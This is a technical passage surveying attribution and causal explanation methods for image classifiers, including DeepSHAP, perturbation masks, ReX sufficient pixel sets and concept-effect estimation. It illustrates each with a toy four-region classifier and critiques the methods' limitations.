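Averaging over photographs as baselines also changes which images the classifier processes. The intermediate images are dimmed copies of the original when the baseline is black, but blends of two photographs when the baseline is another photograph, and these blends are probably further from anything in the training data. When Erion and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 benchmarks, expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17, but often by very little (3.73 against 3.67 on one benchmark). The data were synthetic and had correlated features, so the comparison does not establish which method is better for photographs.

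The number of random draws also matters. Captum uses five by default, while the corresponding function in the SHAP library uses 200. For the toy classifier, C's score of 0.67 would have a standard error of 0.13 with five draws and 0.02 with 200. Captum's documentation recommends supplying more than one baseline and describes a fallback to zero when the user supplies none. With that fallback and no added noise, GradientSHAP is a rough estimate of Integrated Gradients from a single baseline.

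### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP is based on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with finite differences. DeepLIFT runs the network on the image and on a reference input, which serves as the baseline. At each unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, then multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, much as backpropagation multiplies gradients. In the one-input network, with a reference of 0, the input to the ReLU changes from 1 to −1 and its output changes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and *x* scores ½ × 2 = 1. The score is not zero, even though the function is flat at this input, because the ratio covers the whole change from the reference.

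The rules for computing the ratios were heuristics. Lundberg and Lee proposed using Shapley values for each small component instead, since these are easy to calculate for a linear unit, a maximum or a function of one input. Chaining them approximates the Shapley values for the whole network, assuming that the features are independent and, in effect, that the network is linear. According to *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), the result is exact if the model is linear throughout. Users generally average over several references; *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* used 50, sampled at random from the data.

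DeepSHAP can differ from the Shapley values even when each component divides its credit correctly. For example, one can build the toy classifier from two components as max(*c*, min(*a*, *b*)), which has the correct output for every way of showing or hiding the regions. The minimum divides its credit equally between A and B, and the maximum does the same between C and the output of the minimum. DeepSHAP therefore gives A and B ¼ each and C ½, whereas the Shapley values are ⅙, ⅙ and ⅔. The values differ because A and B reach the maximum as a single input, so they count as one player there.

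Adding a redundant step gives max(max(*c*, min(*a*, *b*)), *c*). This computes the same function, but the scores become ⅛, ⅛ and ¾. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to DeepLIFT. The chain rule holds for gradients but not for finite differences, so the scores can depend on the network's wiring as well as on the function it computes. Integrated Gradients does not have this problem. The size of DeepSHAP's error in a real network is hard to know, because checking it would require the Shapley values that the method is meant to avoid calculating.

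### Searching for a single mask

Gradients also make it possible to search for one informative mask instead of averaging over many. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class score. Their mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel *u*, where 1 keeps the pixel and lower values blur it. The search minimises

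λ₁ Σᵤ (1 − *m*(*u*)) + λ₂ Σᵤ |∇*m*(*u*)|^β + *f*(*x* under *m*).

The first term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the amount of the image hidden. The second is a smoothness penalty, which grows when neighbouring mask values differ (β is 3 in the experiments). The third is the class score, averaged over small random shifts of the image relative to the mask. A preserving version instead looks for the smallest region that keeps the class score high.

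The resulting masks were often smaller than the heat maps of other methods. For a picture of a CD player, the mask covered the player and left out the speakers beside it. In a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper, but hiding the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Hiding a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply. An advantage of masks is that a user can check them this way, by applying the mask and running the classifier once.

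For the toy classifier, the smallest preserving mask keeps C and hides everything else. The smallest destroying mask hides C together with either A or B. Unlike the attribution scores, these masks show that C is enough by itself and that no single region is necessary. However, the preserving mask does not show that A and B together would also be enough, and a search that returns only one destroying mask chooses arbitrarily between hiding A and hiding B.

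Saturation also affects the search. If the search started from the complete image, the toy classifier's gradient would be 0 and the mask would never change. Fong and Vedaldi instead start from a blurred disc in the middle of the picture, just large enough to suppress the class score by 99 per cent. This avoids the region where the gradient is 0, but gradient descent only finds a nearby solution, so the final mask may depend on where the search began.

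### How a mask can exploit the classifier

A mask for a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 values, and gradient descent can adjust all of them to lower the class score. It can do this by hiding the object, or by drawing a pattern to which the network happens to respond oddly. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that added intricate swirls around the rim of a cup, and another that left a pole in place but put sharp artefacts in the sky. The classifier no longer recognised either picture. Such masks resemble adversarial examples, images with small changes computed to fool a network, and they exist because training never corrected the network's responses to pictures of this kind.

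Fong and Vedaldi use several measures against this. The smoothness penalty discourages fine patterns, and they also learn the mask on a 28 × 28 grid and enlarge it, so it can't contain very fine ones. Because of the random shifts, a pattern has to work in several positions, and blur creates fewer sharp edges than a constant colour.

These measures restrict the shape of the mask, which is only indirectly related to whether the classifier responds normally. The flatworm image that was classified as a crossword puzzle had large square patches removed, so coarse masks can cause odd responses too. A smooth mask may also fail to show that a classifier depends on thin lines or a scattered texture. And the odd responses are part of how the classifier behaves. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge this but want to describe its behaviour under normal conditions, which seems reasonable as long as the user knows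 that the explanation covers only those conditions.

### Fixing the area in advance

The 2017 objective adds up a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the trade-off between them, and different weights give different masks. The change can be abrupt, as the toy classifier shows. Leaving smoothness aside, a mask that hides C and A adds 2λ₁ to the objective and lowers the output by 1. This is the best mask at λ₁ = 0.4, but at λ₁ = 0.6 the best mask for the same classifier hides nothing.

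Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed this trade-off. They fix the area *a* of the visible region as a share of the image and look for the mask of that area that gives the highest class score:

*m*ₐ = the mask that maximises *f*(*x* under *m*), among smooth masks of area *a*.

To hold the area fixed, they sort the mask's values and penalise any difference from a list with the right number of zeros followed by ones. They build each mask out of soft-edged bumps, which limits how quickly its values can change and replaces the smoothness penalty. They then repeat the search for several areas and report the smallest area at which the class score reaches a chosen threshold, normally the score of the complete image. For one photograph of a porcupine, the best 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the complete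 image.

This is an improvement, because "the best tenth of the image" has a clear meaning, unlike "the best mask at λ₁ = 10⁻⁴". Someone still has to choose the strength of the blur, the width of the bumps and the threshold, although Fong and colleagues suggest that the method removes every setting. They also infer that no smaller mask would reach the threshold, but this is true only among smooth masks, and only if the search has found the best one. They tried six areas between 5 and 80 per cent, so the true minimum could lie between two of them.

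If the mask's area is too large, it may highlight regions the classifier ignores. When a quarter of the toy image is visible, the best mask keeps C. When half is visible, keeping C and D works as well as keeping A and C or keeping A and B, so the search may highlight D even though the classifier doesn't use it.

### Filling the gap with generated content

Besides making the mask smooth, one can try to make the altered image look natural. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduces FIDO, which fills the hidden part of the image using a generative network trained to complete photographs with holes in them. FIDO learns a probability for each pixel rather than one graded mask. At every step it draws on/off masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities so that a small visible region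 keeps the class score high. This took about a minute per image.

Chang and colleagues also searched for the smallest region whose deletion destroys the class score, and found more artefacts. They suspect that this task is too easy, because the altered image only has to look slightly more like any of 999 other classes, whereas preserving the score requires it to look like one particular class. This is a good reason to trust preserving masks somewhat more than destroying ones.

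The FIDO paper reports that less of the highlighted area fell outside a hand-drawn box around the object in a test on 1,971 images, and takes this as evidence that generated content helps. But overlap with a box does not measure faithfulness to the classifier. The generator may also restore what the mask was supposed to remove. If a goose's body is left unmasked, the generator may fill in a head, and the head will then seem unimportant even if the classifier depends on it. FIDO therefore measures the effect of removing content that cannot be inferred from the rest of the image, which differs from the effect of removing the pixels.

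### Masks from a trained explainer

Optimising a new mask for every image is slow, so several researchers have trained a second network to produce explanations directly. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced one called L2X. The user chooses a number *k*, and the explainer selects the *k* patches with the highest mutual information with the classifier's answer, meaning the patches that most reduce one's uncertainty about it. Mutual information is too hard to calculate directly, so they train another network *q* to predict the classifier's answer from the selected patches. The explainer and *q* learn together, by maximising the average over many images of

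Σ_y *P*(*y* | *x*) × log *q*(*y* | selected patches),

where *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to class *y*. Covert and colleagues point out that *q* is in effect a surrogate for the classifier, and that the interpretation in terms of information holds only if *q* has learned the correct probabilities.

Because the explainer and *q* are trained together, the explainer could select a patch at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for another, and *q* could learn to predict the class from the patch's position alone. Chen and colleagues checked the selections with the original classifier, which could not have learned such a code. On handwritten 3s and 8s, its prediction from four of the 49 patches matched its prediction from the whole image 95.8 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence for this dataset, but the dataset is an easy one because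 it has only two classes and the black that replaced the other patches is also the normal background.

In *Learning to Explain*, Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023) use a copy of the classifier as the starting point for their photograph explainer. They train this copy on one image from each of 1,000 classes, then adjust it for up to 25 steps on the image to be explained. In both stages, they keep the version whose map does best on a deletion-type test, which is also one of the tests they use to compare their method with others.

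*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains the explainer directly on the deletion and insertion scores. Each score is the area under the curve of the class score as pixels are removed from the image, or added to a blank one, in order of attribution. Gradient descent can't normally optimise these scores, because a small change in an attribution either leaves the pixel order unchanged or abruptly swaps two pixels. Schinagl and colleagues therefore replace the strict order with a table of soft assignments, in which a pixel can be, say, 70 per cent in first place and 30 per cent in second. The trained explainer produces an attribution for every pixel in one pass, with a few optional refinement steps.

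Training an explainer on this objective can favor odd patterns of pixels, just as optimizing an unconstrained mask can. To prevent this, Schinagl and colleagues rank the cells of a grid during training instead of single pixels, and they vary the size of the grid. The finished maps follow the outlines of objects closely. But training only rewarded the ranking of cells, so the finest detail probably comes partly from what the explainer has learned about objects in general. Good deletion and insertion scores are also weaker evidence for these maps than for others, because the explainer was trained to optimize those scores.

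In the toy classifier, a ranking of regions can get perfect deletion and insertion scores and still be wrong. The best possible deletion score is ¼, the mean of the outputs after each removal (1, 0, 0 and 0), and the best insertion score is 1. The orders C, A, B, D and C, A, D, B both achieve these scores, but the second puts D, which the classifier ignores, ahead of B, which it uses.

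## Causal explanations as small sets of sufficient pixels

In the toy classifier, C is enough by itself to keep the output at 1, while A and B work only as a pair. The attribution scores do not show this, but a list of the sets of regions that are just enough to keep that output, {C} and {A, B}, would. Hana Chockler, Joseph Halpern and their co-authors define an explanation of an image classification as one such set, and they derive the definition from a general theory of causes.

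### From actual causes to sufficient pixels

Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the theory of actual causality. The obvious test of whether one event caused another, checking whether the second would have happened without the first, fails when there is a backup cause. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) use a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown hers.

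In Halpern's later version of the theory, a set of variables with particular values is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. the variables do have those values and the outcome did occur;
2. changing the variables would have prevented the outcome, if necessary with some other variables fixed at the values they actually had; and
3. no smaller part of the set meets condition 2.

Suzy's throw passes the test because Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and with that fact held fixed, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown.

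Halpern defines an explanation relative to a set of possible situations. It must guarantee the outcome in all of them, contain nothing superfluous, and include part of an actual cause in every situation where both the explanation and the outcome hold. Chockler and Halpern prove that the last requirement follows from the others if, roughly, the variables do not influence one another and some setting of them would change the outcome.

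The model of visible and masked pixels that Chockler and colleagues use, which has no arrows between pixels, meets these conditions. There is nothing like Billy's rock to hold fixed, so the definition shrinks to two conditions. A set *E* of pixels explains a classification if

1. the classifier returns the original class when only the pixels in *E* are visible and the baseline replaces all the others; and
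2. no proper subset of *E* has this property.

A set that meets both conditions is a minimal sufficient set. A minimal set need not be the smallest one. In the toy classifier, {A, B} is minimal because neither region is sufficient alone, even though {C} is smaller. {C, D} is sufficient but not minimal.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

Checking the first condition takes one run of the classifier. The second would also be easy to check if classifiers were monotonic, meaning that showing more of an image never made the classifier stop assigning the class. One could then hide each pixel of *E* in turn, and *E* would be minimal if the class changed every time.

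Image classifiers are not monotonic, so adding pixels to a sufficient set can change the answer. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a set of pixels that was enough for ResNet-50 to answer "ladybug". When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph (ten according to the caption, 20 according to the text), the answer changed to "eft", a young newt. ResNet-50 answered "ladybug" again for the complete photograph. A set might therefore still be sufficient without three of its pixels even if removing just one changes the answer. In general, the only sure way to check that no smaller subset is sufficient is to try them all, and a set of 1,000 pixels has about 10³⁰¹ subsets.

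Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete. A smaller sufficient set is enough to refute minimality, but minimality can be confirmed efficiently only if P = NP. Their proof turns an arbitrary logical formula into a classifier with one pixel for each of the formula's yes-or-no variables. The classifier outputs 1 when either the formula holds or every pixel is visible, but not both. If the formula can never hold, the output is 1 only for the complete image, so the complete image is a minimal sufficient set. If the formula can hold, then either some smaller set also gives 1 or the complete image gives 0. A fast test of minimality would therefore also quickly determine whether a given formula can be true, which is a standard hard problem.

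The example also shows that "sufficient" has a narrow meaning here. The ladybug pixels were sufficient against a blank background, but were no longer sufficient when a little more of the ladybug appeared.

### Two definitions of responsibility

To find approximate explanations, Chockler and colleagues first rank the pixels by responsibility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a pixel counts as a cause. Responsibility has two definitions in the literature.

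A pixel's *sufficient responsibility* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no such set contains it. For the toy classifier, C scores 1 because its smallest set is {C}, A and B each score ½ because theirs is {A, B}, and D scores 0 because it is in no minimal sufficient set.

The other definition uses contingency sets. A contingency set for a pixel is a set of other pixels that one can hide without changing the class, but after which hiding this pixel does change it. The pixel's responsibility is

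1 / (1 + size of its smallest contingency set),

or 0 if it has none. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives an example with four binary inputs. Changing the first input changes the label, so its responsibility is 1. Changing the second changes the label only if the third and fourth have changed too, so its responsibility is ⅓.

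In the toy classifier, hiding C from the complete image has no effect, because A and B remain. If A is already hidden, hiding C changes the output to 0. So {A} is a contingency set for C, and C scores ½. A and B also score ½, each with {C} as its contingency set.

For this classifier, both definitions give a region a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of changes that includes the region and flips the output. The scores differ because the changes start from opposite ends.

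| Definition | Starting image | Smallest changes that flip the output | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient sets | Everything hidden | Show C; show A and B | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Contingency sets | Everything visible | Hide C and A; hide C and B | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Both rows are correct. Only C can produce the output alone, but when everything is visible, removing C has no more effect than removing A or B.

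### ReX step by step

ReX is the tool in which Chockler and colleagues implement their definition. It needs only the classifier's answers, and it works as follows.

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of one, two or three visible rectangles, with the baseline elsewhere. This makes 14 images.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility that depends on which of these images kept the original class.
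4. Take a combination that kept the class and split its rectangles into four again. If the combination needs two rectangles, split one while the other stays visible, then swap them. By default, ReX follows only the combination with the smallest area.
5. Continue until the rectangles have fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
6. Share out each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels. Then start again from a new random split, 20 times in all by default, and average the results into a responsibility map.
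7. Begin with a fully masked image and reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns. The visible pixels are the explanation.

Chockler and colleagues state that step 3 computes sufficient responsibility exactly for the four rectangles, but the procedure they print does not. For each rectangle, it considers the images in which the rectangle is visible, the class survives and, according to the accompanying text, hiding the rectangle would change the class. It finds the smallest number *k* of hidden rectangles among these images and returns 1/(*k* + 1). If the rectangles are the toy classifier's four regions, the procedure returns their contingency scores. The best image for C hides only A, so *k* is 1 and C scores ½. The best image for A or B hides only C, which again gives ½, and no image qualifies for D.

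The pseudocode also leaves out the condition that hiding the rectangle must change the class. If followed literally, it would count the unaltered image for every region, give all four regions a score of 1 and stop.

Yet the same paper contains an example that fits the sufficient-set definition. The two left-hand quarters of its image are both needed for the classification, and each has a responsibility of 0.5. The printed procedure would give each a responsibility of 1, since hiding either quarter of the complete image already changes the class. The *resp_maps* page of ReX's documentation lists a responsibility function that takes one altered image at a time. This also suits sufficient sets better, because a contingency set involves comparing two images. However, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, write that responsibility is concentrated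 on the pixels that occur most often in successful combinations. A plain count of such occurrences would resemble RISE and would give D some responsibility, since D is visible in five of the ten patterns with an output of 1. The software is probably meant to follow the sufficient-set definition, but its published descriptions are inconsistent.

The choice of formula can affect the result. With scores of ½, ½, 1 and 0, step 7 reveals C and stops. With A, B and C tied at ½, it might reveal A before C and return {A, C}, even though C alone is sufficient. The final set is still sufficient under any of the formulas, because step 7 stops only when the classifier returns the original class.

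### Cost and approximation

The number of classifier runs grows at most in proportion to 2*ˢ* × *n* × *N*, where *s* is the number of rectangles in a split, *n* the number of pixels and *N* the number of starting splits. For a 224 × 224 image and the default settings, this product is about 16 million in the worst case, where ReX refines the whole image down to single pixels. If ReX follows one rectangle of average size each time, it gets below ten pixels after seven rounds of 14 runs, or about 2,000 runs for 20 starting splits. Following combinations of several rectangles takes more runs. Revealing one pixel at a time in step 7 would add another 2,000 runs for an explanation that covers 4 per cent of the image. The total is in the same range as the 4,000 to 8,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE.

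This saving depends on the assumption that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail, for instance when a few important pixels are scattered among irrelevant ones, but say that they do not see such failures in practice. They would be hard to detect, because nobody can compute the exact responsibilities of a photograph's pixels for comparison. The same difficulty affects the claim that the explanations are very close to minimal. Chockler and colleagues support it by noting how small the explanations are, but an explanation that covers 4 per cent of an image is far from minimal if 1 per cent would be sufficient.

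Exact comparison is possible for much simpler classifiers. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) computes the true answers in exponential time for classifiers that are Boolean formulas over tabular data, and uses those answers to evaluate explanation tools. It introduces a version of ReX for this purpose, called B-ReX. B-ReX differs from the image version in important ways, so its accuracy on Boolean formulas would be little evidence of ReX's accuracy on photographs.

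The responsibility map also depends on the number of starting splits. Chockler and colleagues show this with a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. After one start the map was crude. Later it had a peak on either side of the person, and after 100 starts the area around the rear tyre dominated. The rear tyre alone was enough for "bus", whereas the set around the front tyre also included a sliver of the rear one.

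### Necessary and complete sets

A sufficient set need not be necessary, as C shows. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a necessary explanation as a minimal set whose masking changes the class while the rest of the image stays visible. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. For the toy classifier, the necessary sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are also the complete sets.

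In a monotonic classifier, every necessary set must overlap every sufficient set, because the class stays the same as long as any sufficient set remains visible. In the toy classifier, a necessary set must therefore include C, to overlap {C}, and A or B, to overlap {A, B}. But in real networks, a necessary set may share no pixels with some sufficient set.

To approximate a complete explanation, Kelly and Chockler go through the pixels in the order ReX ranks them, revealing each one on a blank image and masking it in the original. They stop when the network assigns the original class to the revealed pixels and no longer assigns it to the masked image. The masked image's new class can be informative. After they masked the complete explanation for "colobus", a kind of monkey, ResNet-50 classified the image as "guenon", another kind. The masked pixels were around the muzzle, so the network apparently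 used the muzzle to tell the two apart rather than to recognise a monkey.

A sufficient set of pixels can preserve the network's answer but greatly reduce its confidence, the probability that the network gives to that answer. ResNet-50 classified one photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but a very small sufficient set gave the same answer with a confidence of only 0.04. This can happen because, with 1,000 classes, even the top class can have a low probability. The complete explanation had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the photograph itself, and 82 per cent of the image had to be visible before the confidence matched the original 0.6. On average, matching the original confidence took about 53 per cent of the image. A very small sufficient set therefore shows where there is enough evidence for the class, but much less about why the network had that level of confidence. An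 explanation can be required to keep a given share of the original confidence, but this makes the set larger.

### Several explanations for one image

Most methods return one explanation, but a picture of a cat may contain several sets of pixels that are each enough for the classifier to label it "cat". Chockler and Halpern give as examples the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, and the front paws and fur. They compare this to an election in which three voters all support a candidate who needs only one vote, so any one vote explains the victory. Under an earlier adaptation of Halpern's definition, only the three votes together would explain it, which seems wrong.

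An image can have an enormous number of explanations. Sperner's theorem limits an image with *n* pixels to (*n* choose *n*/2) minimal sufficient sets, rounding *n*/2 down. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, show that this limit can be reached. For example, if a classifier checks whether at least half the pixels are green and the image is entirely green, every set of half the pixels is an explanation. For four regions the limit is six explanations, and the toy classifier has two.

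Their tool, MultEX, searches for a few clearly different explanations. It places a circular window at random on ReX's responsibility map and runs the classifier on the pixels inside it. If the classifier does not return the class, MultEX enlarges the window, and if that does not help, moves it towards an area of higher average responsibility. Once the pixels in the window are sufficient for the class, MultEX removes those that aren't needed. It then keeps as many of the resulting sets as it can within a limit on their overlap.

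With no overlap allowed, the search found at least two explanations for 92 per cent of 3,923 ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-50, and three was the most common number. When each explanation had to keep at least 90 per cent of the original confidence, it found two or more for only 48 per cent. The search can miss explanations, so these are minimum figures. For about half of the photographs, then, hiding one confident explanation would leave another intact elsewhere in the image.

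A second explanation can also expose a fault. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a tennis player as "racket". Two of the pixel sets that MultEX found included part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23, but a third consisted of part of the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two would have concluded that the network was recognising the racket.

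### Are pixels causally independent?

An explanation reduces to a minimal sufficient set only under the assumption that pixels do not influence one another. A photograph with a cat's ear in one place usually has a cat's eye nearby, which may make the assumption look implausible. In the paper on multiple explanations, Chockler and colleagues reply that covering the ear does not change the pixels that show the eye, and that a photograph with an object in front of the cat is a valid image.

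This defence succeeds for the question ReX is meant to answer. A classifier receives a list of numbers, and a program can overwrite any of them without changing the rest, so their independence is a fact about the input file and needs no evidence from photographs. This independence does not extend to the scene. If this cat had no ears, the fur and background behind them would come into view and the shadows would change, so whether the network would still recognise it is a different question.

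Chockler and Halpern were more cautious in 2024, writing that pixels in an image may well have causal connections that no current method takes into account. They describe two pixels where switching on the first switches off the second. The 2026 paper refers readers to theirs for a deeper discussion of independence, but states more firmly that the model without connections is accurate. Connected pixels might exist in a camera or a display, but they are hard to imagine in a stored image, so the 2026 paper seems right about stored images.

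Independence, however, removes most of what is distinctive about the causal theory. The device that handles the Suzy and Billy example is no longer needed, which leaves a search for a small set of pixels that keeps the class. Learning a preserving mask, as in the previous section, has nearly the same goal and uses no theory of causation. ReX differs in that it needs no gradients and requires the original class to rank first, whereas a mask search looks for a high class score. Independence also doesn't make the altered images more natural, because masking pixels breaks the correlations the network learned from, whether or not those correlations are causal.

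### Is one baseline enough?

ReX's default baseline is 0, which it applies after the network's preprocessing. If the preprocessing subtracts the mean colour, as it commonly does, 0 represents that colour rather than black. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that virtually every image ReX creates this way is off-distribution, but they argue that the networks still classify such images sensibly. They point out that the explanations almost always lie inside or overlap the outline a person has drawn around the object.

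As with other methods, agreement with an outline is evidence of plausibility, and a set that merely overlaps the outline may be mostly background. A better argument for ReX is that the original class has to score higher than hundreds of others, which is unlikely to happen by accident on any one altered image. But ReX tries thousands of altered images and keeps the successful ones, so some of those successes are likely to be accidental. Necessary sets are more vulnerable to this problem, because any strange response that changes the class counts as a success.

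The baseline also makes the size of an explanation hard to interpret. Kelly and colleagues compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average explanation covered about 5 per cent of the image for the largest ConvNext and EVA networks, and 23 to 25 per cent for three older Inception networks. Explanations of the same photograph also differed between types of network, with an average overlap between the best networks of each type of 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the large networks may be overfitted and rely on too little of the image. They also suggest that Inception networks cope less well with masked images, in which case an Inception network may need a quarter of the picture to overcome the masking, even if it uses no more evidence than the others on a normal photograph. Repeating the comparison with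 other baselines would help to separate these possibilities.

Kelly and Chockler extend the definition so that an explanation has to keep the class against several backgrounds, which may include other photographs. A set of pixels that passes this test is sufficient for each background, so it must contain a minimal sufficient set for each. (A lemma in their paper reverses this inclusion.) If the backgrounds include every possible content for the other pixels, the result is an abductive explanation, which guarantees the class whatever the rest of the image contains. They prove this equivalence, but ReX's usual output does not have the same guarantee, because their own experiments use only the baseline 0. The full guarantee might not be useful for photographs, because it has to hold even when the other pixels show a large, clear picture of something else, so the explanation would often have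 to cover most of the image. Testing a finished explanation against a few backgrounds takes only one run of the classifier for each and would catch the most fragile explanations.

A fixed baseline causes a problem when the classifier reports that something is absent. If a brain-scan classifier returns "no tumour" for a blank image, the empty set of pixels is sufficient for that result, and it becomes the only explanation of every "no tumour" result. Chockler and Halpern note that existing tools cannot explain absence, partly because a tumour could be anywhere and the pixels have no obvious ranking. They propose using medical knowledge instead. If tumours have a known minimum size, a net of tumour-free pixels spaced more closely than that size would explain why the scan contains none.

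## Causal explanations in terms of concepts and latent factors

Heat maps and sufficient pixel sets both identify regions of an image. If a map highlights a dog's head, the classifier may be using the colour of the fur, the shape of the ears or the texture of the coat, all of which are in the same pixels. *Explaining in Style* (2021) adds that a map can show where to change an image to alter its classification, but not what change to make. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, use the simple case of handwritten digits, noting that the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3 also have a thickness and a slant. An attribution method can highlight these strokes, but its map can't show that the classifier relies on the closed loops rather than the slant.

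To find out whether a property matters to the classifier, one has to change that property and keep the others fixed. Covering pixels can't isolate a property, because it removes colour, shape and texture together. The methods below therefore make a new version of the image, usually with a generative model, which is a network trained to produce realistic pictures. These methods need no baseline, but any mistake the generative model makes can end up in the explanation.

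### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat an image as the result of the concepts in it, such as "car", "bicycle" or "night". Their causal model has two equations:

(*C*₀, …, *C*ₖ) = *h*(ε_C) and *I* = *g*(*C*₀, …, *C*ₖ, ε_I).

The function *h* determines which concepts occur together, *g* turns them into an image *I*, and the two ε terms are independent random variation. An intervention on *C*₀ sets it to 1 (present) or 0 (absent), leaves the other concepts as they were, and runs *g* again. The causal concept effect on a classifier *f* is the difference between its expected outputs under the two interventions:

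CaCE(*C*₀, *f*) = E_g[*f*(*I*) | do(*C*₀ = 1)] − E_g[*f*(*I*) | do(*C*₀ = 0)].

The subscript *g* means that the effect depends on how the images are made. The same classifier may have one "car" effect when the same cut-out car is pasted into every street scene, and a different one when cars appear as they do in real photographs. The definition also assumes that one concept can change without the others changing, which fails if two concepts exclude each other.

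Comparing the classifier's mean output on existing images with and without the concept is simpler, but it gives the wrong answer when the concept is correlated with something else the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for horizontal bars and 0 for vertical ones and ignores their colour. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical bars are red, and the rest are green. The mean output is 0.9 for red bars and 0.1 for green bars, a difference of 0.8. But repainting a bar never changes the output, so the causal concept effect of colour is 0. Goyal and colleagues trained a network on bars with these proportions and found that it learned to ignore colour. TCAV, a method that tests for concepts in a network's internal activations, nevertheless gave colour its maximum score of 1.

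Removing a bicycle from a photograph is harder than repainting a bar, so Goyal and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder draws an image from a code. The decoder also receives the class and the concept as separate inputs, so one can change the concept without changing the code. They estimate the concept's effect on the classifier's output in two ways. One is to draw random codes and decode each with and without the concept. The other is to encode a real image, decode it with the concept reversed, and compare the classifier's outputs on the new image and the original.

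They tested both on datasets where they could also calculate the true effect. One dataset contained images of bars, and the other contained photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object.

| Concept, and its share in each class | True effect | Images with minus images without | VAE, random codes | VAE, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
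| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Red bar, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The estimates from random codes are close to the truth, but they describe the classifier's average behaviour. Only the second kind of estimate can explain a particular image. On these datasets it often found half the true effect or less, although it was accurate on a third dataset, which contains coloured digits. One likely reason for the underestimates is that it compares an original image with a generated one, so the result includes the effect of anything else that encoding and decoding changed.

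### Learning the factors instead of naming them

Goyal and colleagues' method requires images labelled with the concept of interest. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method learns the factors itself, so it does not need these labels, but it does require the classifier's class probabilities and their gradients.

Their generative model *g* builds an image *X* from two groups of latent factors. The *K* causal factors, α, should affect the classifier's output *Y*. The *L* other factors, β, should account for the remaining variation between images without affecting *Y*. In the causal model, α and β both influence *X*, and *X* influences *Y*. All the factors are independent draws from a normal distribution.

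To measure the influence of α on *Y*, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use information flow, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani introduced in 2008:

I(α → *Y*) = ∫ *p*(α) Σ_y *p*(*y* | do(α)) log [*p*(*y* | do(α)) / *q*(*y*)] dα,

where *q*(*y*) is the average of *p*(*y* | do(α)) over all values of α. Information flow is therefore large if setting α to different values gives very different output probabilities, and zero if it makes no difference.

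Independence makes this quantity much easier to calculate. Averaging over β, the effect of setting α is

*p*(*y* | do(α)) = ∫ *p*(β) *p*(*y* | α, β) dβ.

If one merely observes α, the average uses *p*(β | α) in place of *p*(β). Because α and β are independent, these are equal, so *p*(*y* | do(α)) = *p*(*y* | α). It follows that *q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*), and the formula becomes

∫ *p*(α) Σ_y *p*(*y* | α) log [*p*(*y* | α) / *p*(*y*)] dα = I(α; *Y*),

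which is the mutual information between α and *Y*. The coloured bars show why the step needs independence. Colour and orientation were correlated there, so the mutual information between colour and output was 0.53 bits, although the information flow was 0.

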